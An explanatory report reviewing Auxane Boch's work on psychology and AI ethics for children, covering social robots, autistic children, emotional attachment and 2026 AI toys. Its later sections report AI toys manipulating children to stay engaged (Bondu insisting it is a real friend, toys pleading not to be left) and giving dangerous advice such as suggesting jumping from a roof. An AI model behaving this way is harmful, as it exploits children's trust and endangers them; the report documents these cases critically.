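# Auxane Boch on AI ethics for children and young people

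## Who Auxane Boch is and how she uses psychology in AI ethics

Auxane Boch is a cyberpsychologist and AI ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Cyberpsychology is the study of how digital technology affects thought, feeling and behaviour. Boch studies how chatbots, video games and social robots (robots that interact with people through speech, gesture or expression) affect their users, and she argues that the findings should shape the rules for designing such products. She treats children as needing special care because of their developmental vulnerability, meaning that their judgement, self-control and social understanding are still forming, which leaves them more exposed to harm. Much of her work is co-written and reviews other researchers' experiments.

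She took a bachelor's degree in psychology at the Université Savoie Mont Blanc in France and a master's in cyberpsychology at the Institute of Art, Design and Technology in Dún Laoghaire, Ireland. There she looked at how video games can lead players to reflect on their attitudes to AI, as she recounts in *WAILabs Psych Corner*, a blog post for the organisation Women in AI. She then took a doctorate at TUM, where she is now Associate Research Director at the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI).

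The IEAI brings engineers, social scientists and ethicists together to develop guidance for AI. TUM founded it in 2019 with $7.5 million from Facebook, spread over five years. Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) reported concern about "ethics washing", in which a company claims to act ethically to stave off regulation. Christoph Lütge, the institute's head, replied that written statements left it "entirely free" in its choice of research. The IEAI lists Facebook's parent company, Meta, among its past and current supporters, alongside public funders such as the German research ministry. Meta makes products of the kind Boch studies, and Lütge supervised her dissertation, but neither fact counts against any particular argument of hers.

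Boch also coordinates alignAI, a doctoral network that began work in May 2025 with €3.5 million in EU funding, according to the IEAI. Its 17 doctoral candidates study how to align large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with human values. They focus on education, mental health and news. One of the doctoral positions at the IEAI covers the effects of these models on vulnerable groups.

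### The gap in the guidelines

Boch explains her method most fully in her doctoral dissertation, *From Pixels to Principles* (2025), which consists of a framework and four essays she wrote with colleagues.

Boch distinguishes interactive systems from interactional ones. Interactive systems, such as video games, let people act within a digital environment and change it as they go. Interactional systems, such as chatbots, communicate with people much as a person or an animal would. A game whose characters can hold a conversation is both. Somewhat confusingly, she calls both kinds "interactional technologies".

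Boch starts from the objection that the ethical guidelines governments, engineers and expert groups have written for AI name values but make little use of what psychologists know about them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls for AI that is fair and explainable. The engineers' association IEEE puts human well-being at the centre. AI4People, a European framework that Lütge helped to write, lists beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Boch accepts these values. But a designer who reads that a product must respect autonomy does not learn what autonomy consists of or how to tell whether the product has weakened it. She similarly objects that international rules mention psychological harm without defining it.

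Boch argues that psychology should contribute in four areas. The first is well-being, which for psychologists includes both pleasure and a sense of purpose. An AI companion may meet a lonely person's need for company but still replace friends over time. Boch says that because secure relationships and a good environment matter greatly in childhood and adolescence, the makers of AI for those ages must consider its long-term effect on social and emotional development. Few psychologists would dispute that, but the support she cites is a single 2019 paper by Gómez-López, Viejo and Ortega-Ruiz, which covers only adolescents' well-being and their romantic relationships. She also doesn't specify which effects a designer should look for, or at what age.

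The second is autonomy, which she defines as the capacity to make informed, uncoerced decisions that fit one's own interests and values. It differs from independence, since a pupil who follows a teacher's advice because it serves the pupil's own goals is acting autonomously. Boch worries about systems that recommend content based on past behaviour, because what held a user's attention yesterday may conflict with what they want in the long run.

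The third area where she applies psychology is understandability. Guidelines often call for transparency, but an accurate explanation can still be useless. People understand a system when they can picture how it works well enough to predict what it will do and when it will fail. Too much detail overloads them and can reduce their trust. An explanation therefore has to suit the person receiving it, and by the same reasoning, a child will often need a different explanation from the one that helps a parent.

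The last is cultural values. People in different cultures rank values differently, and a designer who assumes one ranking builds it into the product. Boch recommends value-sensitive design, a method in which designers find out what the people affected care about and turn it into requirements.

She also lists the branches of psychology and gives each a task. She assigns age-appropriate design to developmental psychology, and educational products to the psychology of teaching and learning. Age-appropriate design means that a product's content, defaults and data use fit the age of its likely users.

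### From a finding to a guideline

It remains to explain how psychological knowledge becomes ethical advice. Boch describes four routes, one for each essay.

Boch worked deductively, starting from principles and applying them to a technology, in an essay on care robots with Seamus Ryan, Alexander Kriebitz, Lameck Mbangula Amugongo and Lütge. They merged the principles of medical ethics with those of AI4People, assessed care robots under each principle in turn, and worked through three conflicts, including one between a patient's autonomy and dependence on the machine. Psychology is relevant to the assessment because judging whether a robot undermines a patient's autonomy requires some knowledge of how ill or frail people make decisions and come to rely on help.

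The inductive route goes from an observed effect to a guideline. In an essay on social robots, Boch and Bethany Thomas collect experiments and draw advice from them. In one, a 2012 study by Lee and colleagues, a robot gave 21 people snacks over several weeks. When the robot used its memory of people to personalise its behaviour, they cooperated with it more and developed more of a relationship with it. Boch and Thomas suggest that tailoring robots to their users may be the best way to achieve good interactions.

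Twenty-one people is a small sample for that, and a larger one would still leave a gap in the reasoning. The experiment is evidence that personalisation strengthens a bond, but whether a stronger bond is desirable is a question of values. It may well be desirable with a robot that reminds an adult to take medicine, but the same result could count as a warning about a toy in a child's bedroom. The inductive route therefore needs a principle at some point, even if nobody states it at the start.

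The following example of the two routes is not Boch's own. Suppose a company plans a homework chatbot for ten-year-olds. On the deductive route, it starts with autonomy, which depends on self-regulation, and a ten-year-old's self-regulation is still developing. Late in the evening, with fractions still to do, many children will take a finished answer if they can get one, including some who want to be good at maths. A chatbot that gives full solutions on request works against that longer-term goal. So the company decides, before selling the product, that the chatbot should ask for an attempt first and then give a hint.

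On the inductive route, a school tries the chatbot for a term and the teachers watch what happens. Suppose they find that homework marks go up, marks in tests without the chatbot go down, and the children stop asking one another for help. The fall in test marks leads to much the same guideline about hints. The loss of help between classmates might lead to a new guideline, for instance that the chatbot should sometimes suggest that a child ask a friend. A company thinking about autonomy would probably have missed this problem. The drawback is that a class spends a term with a flawed product before anyone finds the flaw.

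Boch's third route combines the two, as in a chapter on video games she wrote with Thomas, Wanick and Clifford. The chapter begins with broad ethical concerns about players' thinking, mental health and social behaviour, then uses research on particular features of games to make them more specific. It reports a 2017 study by Koivula and colleagues in two Finnish daycare centres, where children who played a game called Emotion Detectives got better at recognising and interpreting emotions among their peers. Boch and her co-authors conclude from this and similar studies that designers can strengthen players' social skills by building cooperation into games. This gives designers more practical advice than the general principle that games should be good for players, though a study of two daycare centres cannot establish how far the benefit extends.

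The fourth route, which she calls integrative, uses public discussion to help people think critically about AI, with a game as the means. With five colleagues in Britain and Ireland, Boch had participants play chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player plays an android facing moral choices. In a first study of 35 people, those who played as the android became more open to machines as carers and more likely to believe that a machine could become conscious, but their trust in AI did not change. A second study, of 50 people, added a meeting with an artificial agent in virtual reality. Players identified more strongly with the android, but this did not consistently lead them to trust or imitate the agent more, or to judge AI differently in moral terms.

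Those results come from the paper's abstract, which is a safer guide than Boch's summary elsewhere in the dissertation. The summary is more positive and includes a greater willingness to attribute moral responsibility to AI. A game like this may well start a conversation, but the two studies give little reason to expect it to change people's views broadly.

### Moral panics

Boch opens the dissertation by warning that public discussion can also turn into moral panic. She takes the term from Cohen's work of the 1970s, where it means that people come to see something as a threat to society's values and interests. Her main example is violence in video games. After the massacre at Columbine High School in the United States in April 1999, many people blamed games such as Doom and Quake, which the killers had played. Boch counters with a Polygon article reporting that only 4 of 33 school shooters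 studied between 1980 and 2014 were fans of video games. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because she gives no comparison with other young people of the same period, and far fewer people played video games in the earlier part of it.

The chapter on video games has better evidence. Some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find that violent games make players more aggressive. Several studies with methods registered in advance, to guard against selective reporting, found no such effect. Boch and her co-authors call the statistical link "weak at best", suggest that competition, frustration or a fast pace may account for some of it, and regard the debate as unsettled. They say violent games are much more strongly linked to desensitisation, a dulled response to violence. But the study they cite is about a sexualised game heroine and women's body image, so the claim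 needs other support.

Boch expects AI to provoke the same kind of panic, especially where nobody has defined or understood the psychological harm. She proposes studying the effects and building the results into ethics and policy. She sees some value in public alarm, noting that worries about children also led to the age ratings that now appear on games. In a Paris lecture summarised in the IEAI's *From Insight to Impact*, she described AI systems as a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for both remedy and poison, because whether they help or harm depends on their design, context and use.

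The comparison with games is limited. Boch's list of recent alarms includes the fear that chatbots may contribute to suicide. Weak evidence about shooting games doesn't help us judge whether a machine that replies to a distressed teenager's own words is harmful. If the harm is real, waiting for good measurements would leave teenagers exposed to it.

### Limits that Boch acknowledges

Boch names several weaknesses in her dissertation. Combining psychology, ethics and technology design in a single framework can oversimplify them. The ethical frameworks she relies on are largely Western, particularly European, so her conclusions may not hold elsewhere. The dissertation covers healthcare robots, social robots and video games, which are only a fraction of the AI-driven technologies in use. She also calls for standard tools to measure psychological effects over the short, medium and long term,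 but does not supply them. The lack of these tools seems the most serious weakness, because both the inductive route and her answer to moral panics depend on measurement. None of the four essays has children as its main subject.

The IEAI's *Psychology Impact Assessment for Interactional Systems* describes a separate project in which Boch has taken up the measurement problem. It began with four workshops, in which, according to the IEAI, 29 experts from Europe, North America and Oceania identified social, cognitive, emotional and behavioural effects of interactional systems. When Boch presented the findings in February 2025, she warned that such systems can become "digital pacifiers", which comfort people while drawing them into compulsive use. At that stage, the findings rested on expert opinion. The IEAI reported that the team still planned to connect the effects to published research,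 work with experts in Africa, South America and Asia, and develop a framework for quantifying the effects.

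## The robot as a play partner

Boch makes her most favourable case for robots in children's lives in *The Playful Path to Progress*, a 2025 conference paper she wrote with Raphael Max, Kriebitz and Lütge. They argue that social robots can act as play partners for people of all ages, and that such play could support human development. Much of their evidence concerns children. The paper is a conceptual review with no new experiment. They draw on other researchers' studies and don't explain how they chose them.

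### From social play to robots

Boch and colleagues begin with social play, or play with a partner, which lets children practise cooperation, self-control and reading others. Two children building a den have to agree on who fetches the blankets, accept not getting their way and notice when the other is about to walk off. The researchers cite reviews in paediatrics and education that link play to problem-solving, language, emotional control and coping with stress.

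They also say play contributes to moral development, drawing on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who argued that people's moral reasoning grows when others challenge it. Their evidence for this is weaker, because most of the studies they cite are about families, schools or society at large. They mention games only when citing a 1985 paper by Haan.

Next they explain that social play is rewarding, and they attribute the reward to brain chemicals such as dopamine and opioids. Children also learn by watching and copying a partner, and by working out what the partner wants or believes. The authors don't mention that several of the papers they cite for the brain chemistry are about rats, and findings about rats playing together are weak evidence about what a child gets from playing with a robot.

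Boch and colleagues argue that robots can set off some of the same processes. They cite research by Wiese, Metta and Wykowska suggesting that when people see a robot as having intentions, they use brain areas involved in thinking about other people. Robots can also imitate movements and switch between the roles of ally and opponent. Boch and colleagues also claim that robots improve people's learning through imitation, but the 2010 paper they cite for this, by Cakmak and colleagues, is about how robots learn from social partners.

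They conclude that robots could provide social play where human partners are scarce. The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a robot that triggers social responses also builds social skills. A child may laugh with a robot, copy it and wonder what it is thinking, yet get little practice at negotiating, the hard part of play, because the robot has no wishes of its own. To support the inference, researchers would have to measure how children behave with other people after playing with a robot.

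The authors single out autistic children and the elderly as groups that a robot may sometimes serve better than a person would. Autistic children often find social communication difficult. A robot is predictable and doesn't judge, so the authors think it can give these children a safe way to practise. The authors want therapists to use it as part of a wider treatment plan.

The authors also say that robots lack genuine empathy, cannot respond to the full range of human emotions and do worst where someone needs a deep connection. Robots frighten some users and may cost too much for the underfunded schools and clinics that could benefit most from them. The authors warn about privacy and emotional dependence, and call for ethical standards.

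### What the main studies found

Kim, Berkovits and colleagues (2012) provide the best support for the case about autistic children in *Social Robots as Embedded Reinforcers of Social Behavior in Children with Autism*. They tested 24 autistic children aged 4 to 12, all of whom could speak in phrases and had an IQ of at least 70. Each child had three six-minute sessions in random order: one with Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, one with an unfamiliar adult and one with a puzzle game on a touchscreen. A second adult sat beside the child throughout and guided the activities.

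On average, the children produced 43.0 utterances in the robot session, 36.8 in the adult session and 25.2 with the computer game. They directed 13.5 utterances to the robot, the same number as to the adult who took its place. The extra speech went to the adult guiding the session, who received 29.5 utterances when the robot was the partner and 25.5 when the other adult was. Children wanted to know whether the robot dinosaur was real and whether it had a battery.

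That is encouraging, since social therapy is meant to help children talk to people. But the researchers put the human partner at a disadvantage by limiting this adult to remarks such as "That one!" and "Oh, man," to match the robot's small repertoire. The same adult secretly operated the robot dinosaur with a television remote hidden under a clipboard, so the children were responding to a person's decisions about when it should wag its tail.

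The statistical evidence for the robot's advantage over the adult is also weak. Kim and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. Under the more common two-tailed test, neither the extra speech overall nor the extra speech to the guide would have reached the usual 5% threshold. Other results are mixed. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, a later review, includes a single-session study in which participants spoke less with a robot than with a human.

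Boch and colleagues conclude from the Pleo experiment that such robots are "valuable tools" for therapy. Kim and colleagues were more careful, writing that a study of short-term effects cannot by itself show whether a robot is useful in therapy. They noted an earlier school trial in which most children's interaction with a robot declined in the second week.

Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2014) studied this problem of fading novelty in *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction*. At a Portuguese primary school, 16 children aged 8 and 9 played chess against iCat, a robot with an expressive face, once a week for five weeks. The robot used a camera and the state of the game to estimate whether the child was feeling good or bad. It then responded with facial expressions, encouragement, advice or a deliberately poor move. It also greeted children by name and recalled who had won last time.

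The children's ratings of their engagement and of the robot's social presence stayed roughly constant between the first week and the fifth. In an earlier study with a version without the empathic features, some of the ratings had fallen. The children also rated iCat as highly supportive, and all 16 gave the top score to "I can count on iCat." One said he would like to invite it to sleep over.

The study had no control group, so the comparison with the earlier robot is only suggestive. Leite and colleagues also acknowledge that children tend to tell adults what they think adults want to hear. More importantly for the argument about development, the researchers measured what the children thought of the robot, not whether they became better at chess, more confident or kinder to classmates. Boch and colleagues cite this study for the claim that robots are valuable in therapy for autistic children,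 although nothing in it suggests that the pupils were autistic.

The authors also say that children can form social and moral relationships with robots, and that robots may belong to a category separate from humans, animals and artefacts. They cite a 2013 overview by Kahn, whose group had raised the idea in an experiment a year earlier. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues gave 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie chatted about coral, played I Spy and asked for a hug. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, while it protested that it was scared of being alone in the dark.

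In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but also that people could buy and sell it and that it had no right to vote or earn wages. The 15-year-olds attributed less of a mental and social life to it than the younger children did, though more than half still saw it as a partly moral being.

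A robot that says its feelings are hurt invites such answers. Severson and Carlson (2010) had already asked whether children who attribute feelings to robots believe what they say or are pretending, as they might with a doll. Either way, the interviews don't support Boch and colleagues' further claim that these relationships foster social and emotional development. When the University of Washington publicised the experiment, Kahn himself warned that robot nannies might end up "dumbing down relationships" and stunting children's emotional and intellectual growth.

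### Advice for designers

Boch and colleagues draw advice for developers from this literature, an approach similar to the inductive route described in Boch's dissertation. They want robots to express emotion during stories and games because people then enjoy the interaction more and trust the robot more. In a study before the five-week chess trial, Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) found that empathic behaviour improved children's opinion of a robot, but warned that poorly chosen behaviour could worsen it.

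A robot's words should also match its actions, including when it criticises someone. For example, a robot that urges its team to share points shouldn't hoard its own. The authors also recommend that robots adapt to the user. A tutoring robot might change its teaching as a pupil progresses, and a therapy robot might learn how a particular child shows discomfort. Designers should allow for culture too, since eye contact signals interest in some places and disrespect in others. The robot should learn from past interactions so that it keeps meeting users' needs and holding their interest.

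Most of this advice would make a robot more likeable and keep people using it. That is reasonable if engagement helps children develop, but the studies above don't establish that it does. Adaptation may even work against the purpose of social play. A robot that has learned that a child likes dinosaurs will offer them again, which gives the child less reason to compromise than a friend who is sick of dinosaurs and wants to play shops.

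A small German study gives some support to the idea of the robot as a playmate. Eggers and Sievers (2026, *Yeah, I Can Play That*) took Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, to a daycare centre in Lübeck on two days. Groups of about six to ten children, aged 3 to 6, danced to Pepper's music with scarves and balloons or copied rhythms it played. The robot followed a fixed script. The children answered its questions by pressing a yes or no button on its tablet, because speech recognition often fails with young children.

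Eggers and Sievers noticed that the children joined in most when the robot acted as a companion rather than an instructor. They took field notes but collected no systematic data, and they present the results as ideas for further testing. The companion role also came with songs and free dancing, so the three-year-olds may have joined in more because they prefer waving a scarf to copying a rhythm, regardless of how the robot behaves.

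### Taking the robot away

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether play with a robot carries over to people. The researchers recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 in China whose families already had Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot, and who had used it for no more than three months. They randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to have it put away, out of sight and reach, for eight weeks. At the end, they had usable results for 19 children in the group that kept the robot and 18 in the other group.

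The children who kept the robot did worse than the others on the measures of social ability, while their anxiety fell. If the robot had been teaching social skills that carried over to people, these children should have done at least as well as the others. The table shows the average scores at the start and after eight weeks.

| Measure | Source of the score | Kept the robot | Robot put away |
|---|---|---|---|
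| Social motivation (higher is better) | Parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes (higher is better) | Test taken by the child | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Empathy (higher is better) | Parent or guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | Parent or guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | Child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |

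All five differences between the groups at eight weeks were statistically significant. The children liked the robot and rated its usability at 98 out of 100, so poor design doesn't explain the result. One guardian described a boy who answered the robot's questions about emotions correctly but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot may be a "comfort trap" because its predictability calms the child but also reduces the need to cope with less predictable people. Boch and colleagues recommend robots to autistic children for this same predictability. Meng and colleagues did not measure how the children spent their time or how well they tolerated uncertainty, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

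Another weakness is that the guardians knew which group their child was in, and those who had put the robot away may have looked harder for signs of progress. The emotion-reading test is less open to this bias, and its results were in the same direction. The children who lost the robot also had a longer history of autism on average (21 months against 15), but the main results held after adjusting for this.

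A harder problem is that removing the robot changed family life. Eleven of the 18 guardians in that group reported doing more with their child, such as reading together or playing outside. The gains may therefore have come more from parents' attention than from the robot's absence. The distinction matters less for a family deciding whether to buy one, though, because a child loses something when a robot replaces shared reading, even if the robot itself does no harm.

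The trial also had no group of children who had never used the robot. The children who lost the robot may have learned something from it earlier and begun to apply what they learned to people once it was gone. If so, the lesson would be to use such robots for a limited time. Because Qrobot is a general consumer product that families used as they liked, the trial is weak evidence about a robot used within the supervised treatment that Boch and colleagues have in mind.

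An earlier home study suggests that supervised use can go better. According to *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training*, Scassellati and colleagues had 12 autistic children spend half an hour a day for a month with a robot and a caregiver. The children became better at joint attention (focusing on the same thing as another person) with adults when the robot was absent. The group was small, but the case for robot play requires this kind of carry-over to interactions without the robot.

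A caregiver's involvement may explain the difference from the Qrobot trial. In the Pleo experiment too, the robot's advantage was in what the children said to the adult beside them. *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children* similarly reports that seven children started conversations with an adult about a humanoid robot, and some offered explanations for what it had done. A robot may be more useful as something for a child and an adult to talk about than as a replacement for a playmate or parent.

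Meng and colleagues propose that some games should need a parent or sibling to complete them, that activities should end with a task such as telling a parent what the child noticed, and that the robot should gradually play a smaller part. Boch and colleagues make a related suggestion, that robots could encourage users to seek human company, but they include it only in their discussion of ethics and not in their design recommendations. As a design recommendation, it might mean that a chess robot like iCat ends some lessons by sending the child to play a classmate.

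## Talking toys, emotional dependence and children's data

A robot that a child wants to play with every day may also be hard for the child to give up. *Human-robot dynamics* (Boch and Thomas, 2025), the essay on social robots from Boch's dissertation, contains her fullest account of how people become attached to machines. It is a literature review, and most of it concerns adults or users in general.

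### From social cues to reliance

Attachment starts with social cues, such as a face, a voice or the shape of an animal, which lead people to treat a machine as a social partner. People then easily anthropomorphize the machine, attributing human feelings or intentions to it, even when it looks nothing like a person. Boch and Thomas describe a 2015 experiment in which Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy, with a mallet. People hesitated more when the experimenters had given the toy a name and a backstory, and those most inclined to feel concern for others hesitated most.

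Empathy of this kind can grow into a bond, which Boch and Thomas say is stronger when the robot seems to act on its own and to have emotions. They call this bond a para-social relationship, a one-sided relationship that the user may still experience as real. Users may come to trust the robot out of affection, tell it things they would normally keep private and rely on it without using their own judgement.

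The two authors give no threshold for when attachment becomes dependence, but they borrow a distinction between weak and strong attachment from Rabb and colleagues (2022). In a weak attachment, a person has built up good experiences with a robot, or uses it to fill a gap that closer relationships leave. In a strong one, the person regularly turns to the robot when upset, finds comfort there and may be very distressed without it. On this view, a boy who chats to a toy dog every afternoon has at most a weak attachment. It is more worrying if he goes to the dog instead of his father after a bad day at school. Even a strong attachment may be harmless, since plenty of children can't sleep without a particular teddy bear. It becomes emotional dependence when it harms the child or takes the place of other people.

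The evidence for the later steps is thin. Boch and Thomas draw on the psychologist John Bowlby, who argued that early experiences with carers shape how people relate to others throughout life. They also cite a 2018 study by Dziergwa and colleagues in which three people, each with a different attachment style, lived with a robot for ten days. The securely attached person used it most, and the one who tended to avoid closeness used it least. Boch and Thomas say this "confirms" that robots should suit their users' attachment patterns, but three people are far too few to support that conclusion.

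Boch and Thomas also rely on *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), a study in which older adults in two retirement villages met a robot eight times over four weeks. They report that the more attached participants were more susceptible to emotional deception, the belief that a robot really has feelings. It is hard to tell which came first, because believing that a robot has feelings can also lead people to become attached to it.

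Boch had earlier addressed the ethics of social robots in *A Robotic New Hope* (2021), an IEAI brief she wrote with Lucaj and Corrigan. Boch and Thomas cite the brief when they say the consequences of para-social relationships with robots "remain largely unknown".

### Why children may be more vulnerable

When Boch and Thomas discuss attachment, they mention children only in a list with people who have dementia or autism. The play-partner paper more directly names children and the elderly as users who may form attachments that blur the line between human and artificial relationships. Boch and colleagues warn that this could confuse users about what a relationship is and expose them to exploitation. They also warn against relying too heavily on robots, citing the five-week chess study with iCat, but that study did not test for dependence.

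Readers have to piece together Boch's reasons for treating children as more vulnerable from several places. Bowlby held that children have an inborn drive to form attachments, so a machine that seems to care may appeal strongly to them. Empathy is partly a skill that people learn from one another, and Boch and Thomas cite Darling's worry that a robot without realistic emotional responses could hinder its development. They also note that children's moral responses are still developing and that children learn what is acceptable partly from how others react.

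These concerns are reasonable but mostly theoretical. The clearest evidence about children in *Human-robot dynamics* is about violence towards robots, which is a different subject. Yamada and colleagues (2023) found that some children moved from mild to serious abuse of a robot, especially when other children joined in or encouraged them, though most went no further than mild abuse. Bowlby's theory is about the people who look after a child, and it is still an open question whether a toy that replies is more like a carer than a teddy bear.

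### Boch's remedies

Boch's main remedy is for robots to complement human company and encourage users to seek it out. Boch and Thomas give the example of a robot that helps someone call their family. They also want limits on how long a person can use a robot, taking account of age and cognitive ability, and on how much emotion and support it displays.

The second remedy is openness. A robot should repeatedly state, in simple terms, what it can't do and that it is technology that doesn't replace a relationship. In one example, a robot explains that it was trained to assist adults and isn't suited to playing with children. A four-year-old already playing with it is unlikely to stop on hearing this. Boch recognises the general problem in her dissertation, writing that "transparency alone is not enough".

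Her other remedies are data protection and informed consent. Boch and Thomas say that users should learn what information a robot collects and how the company uses it, agree to this explicitly, and have privacy controls that a layperson can use. They suggest asking users to choose their settings again every six months. Boch and colleagues add that users should also be told about the risks of prolonged interaction, and that consent standards are especially important with children. Neither paper explains who should consent for a child, or what should happen if the child wants to keep a robot and the parent doesn't.

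### Conflicts in the advice

Boch and Thomas warn of dependence in the same essay in which they advise designers on making robots more engaging. They recommend robots that hold continuing conversations, for instance using ChatGPT, and that display feelings, offer support and adapt to the user. A few pages later they advise limiting displays of emotion and support, to avoid dependency and distress at separation. They recognise that trust leads people both to use a robot and to rely on it too much, and they call for balance. A designer could reasonably follow either piece of advice, but following both would require knowing how much warmth is too much for a six-year-old, which Boch and Thomas don't specify.

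There is a similar conflict over data. Boch and colleagues advise that robots should learn from past interactions, and give the example of a care robot that learns to recognise signs of anxiety. But they also list collecting data about behaviour, preferences and emotional states as a serious privacy risk. A toy can't learn that a girl goes quiet when she is upset unless it keeps some record of how she usually talks. Boch and colleagues ask for regulations that protect privacy while permitting beneficial uses of data, which mostly restates the problem.

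Some of the safeguards make this worse. Boch and Thomas want robots to direct users with recurring distress to counselling, but a robot can only do so if it has tracked that distress. They also propose setting time limits by "various well-being indicators", which requires measuring those indicators. A toy that monitors for emotional dependence would therefore collect some of the most sensitive data.

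Designers can avoid part of the problem in ways that Boch doesn't spell out. A limit of half an hour a day requires only a clock. A robot that teaches arithmetic can record on the device which sums a child got wrong, without analysing the child's tone of voice. Parents and teachers, rather than the robot, can watch for distress.

The conflict over engagement is harder to resolve through design, because the warmth that makes a robot pleasant also makes it easier to depend on. Boch's most promising remedy for this is to have the robot send the child back to people, since a robot that a child likes may be good at persuading the child to find a friend. But a company that earns more when children use its product for longer has little reason to build such a robot.

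### AI toys in 2026

Neither of these papers discusses AI toys, which use a language model to hold open-ended conversations. Applying Boch's account to these toys is this report's idea, not hers. They are a good test of her account because they give very young children the kind of conversation she recommends.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, from March 2026, describes a project in which the university's researchers observed how children up to the age of five respond to AI toys. The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive, and then interviewed each child and a parent. They surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. The project focused on disadvantaged areas, and the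 researchers kept it small so that they could study the play in detail.

Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Boch's account would predict this sort of response, but Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that it might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. Observing play can reveal affection, but finding out whether any of the children became dependent would take a much longer study.

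Gabbo often responded poorly to children's affection. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." It also misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad", described itself as a happy little bot and proposed to keep the fun going. Goodacre worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. This differs from the dependence Boch describes, in which the machine does give comfort.

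The exchanges also show how companies might misapply Boch's remedies. The reminder about guidelines limits the display of emotion, but it is no use to a five-year-old. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open it and changed the subject. The answer was accurate about what a machine can do, but it spoiled the game. A silent teddy bear would have been a better playmate, because the child could have opened the present for it. For the sad child, Boch's idea of sending users back to people would have worked well if the toy had recognised the child's words correctly and suggested telling a grown-up.

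The Cambridge researchers want clearer privacy policies and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They advise parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in the play. Most parents and educators in the study were open to AI toys and thought they could help children's communication skills.

For its *AI Risk Assessment*, published in January 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. The toys remembered earlier conversations, used the child's name often and appeared to empathise. When a tester raised the problem of overuse, Bondu insisted, "I'm real as your friend." When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. These features are close to the opposite of the safeguards Boch and Thomas recommend,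 although their recommendations for engagement include remembering the user and showing feelings.

Common Sense Media concludes that the toys are designed to create emotional attachment. No children took part in the tests, so they provide evidence about the design but not its effect on children. The Cambridge study partly fills this gap by showing that some young children respond with affection, but neither study measured dependence.

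The testers also judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children. For instance, when a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked where else to jump from, Miko 3 suggested a roof or a window. Common Sense Media contrasts this figure with its poll, in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and infers that the true rate is much higher. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 4% is a share of families, while the 27% is a share of responses in tests where adults deliberately raised subjects such as self-harm.

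The assessment is more useful on data. According to Common Sense Media, AI toys collect voice recordings, transcripts, usage patterns and analyses of emotional tone, often in children's bedrooms. An adaptive robot of the kind Boch describes would need much the same data. In the poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, and 56% did not want the toys to serve as companions.

In December 2026 Amazon began removing most AI chatbot toys for children from its marketplace but left AI companions for adults on sale. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, traces the decision to tests by the consumer group PIRG and by NBC News, and to a letter from more than 150 child advocacy groups. PIRG had found toys that would discuss sexual topics and explain how to light a match. NBC had got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic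 detail. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the campaign group Fairplay listed Curio and Miko among the brands affected.

Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must now get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, but in its statement it did not mention children's attachment to the toys. A toy could avoid every forbidden subject, store its recordings securely and still plead with a child not to leave. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future, so the company may still consider attachment.

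Manufacturers can change such behaviour. In 2025 tests, PIRG found toys that expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. A year later, Giella reports, PIRG found that Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and that its chatbot could be switched off entirely.

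This gives some support to Boch and Thomas, who prefer safeguards to "premature bans". J. Paul Wright of the campaign group Alliance 4 Children disagrees and argues that children should not have AI toys until someone independent has proved them safe. Wright has the better case for the youngest children, because nobody has shown that these toys help a three-year-old, so the child loses very little by waiting for evidence. The case is weaker for a ten-year-old who understands what the toy is. Common Sense Media also distinguishes by age, advising against AI toys for children up to 5 but urging only caution from 6 to 12.

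### Consent under a toy's influence

Informed consent, one of Boch's main remedies, may protect people poorly when the product influences their decision. A social robot works by winning trust and affection. Boch and Thomas report an experiment by Hanoch and colleagues (2021) in which people took more risks when a robot encouraged them to. It is hard to consider a request to keep recording objectively when it comes from a robot one is fond of. Asking again every six months gives people a chance to change their minds, but by then they may be fonder of the robot than when they agreed. Recognising the deception may not help much either. In the study of older adults, those who saw the robot as deceptive also found the interaction more pleasant.

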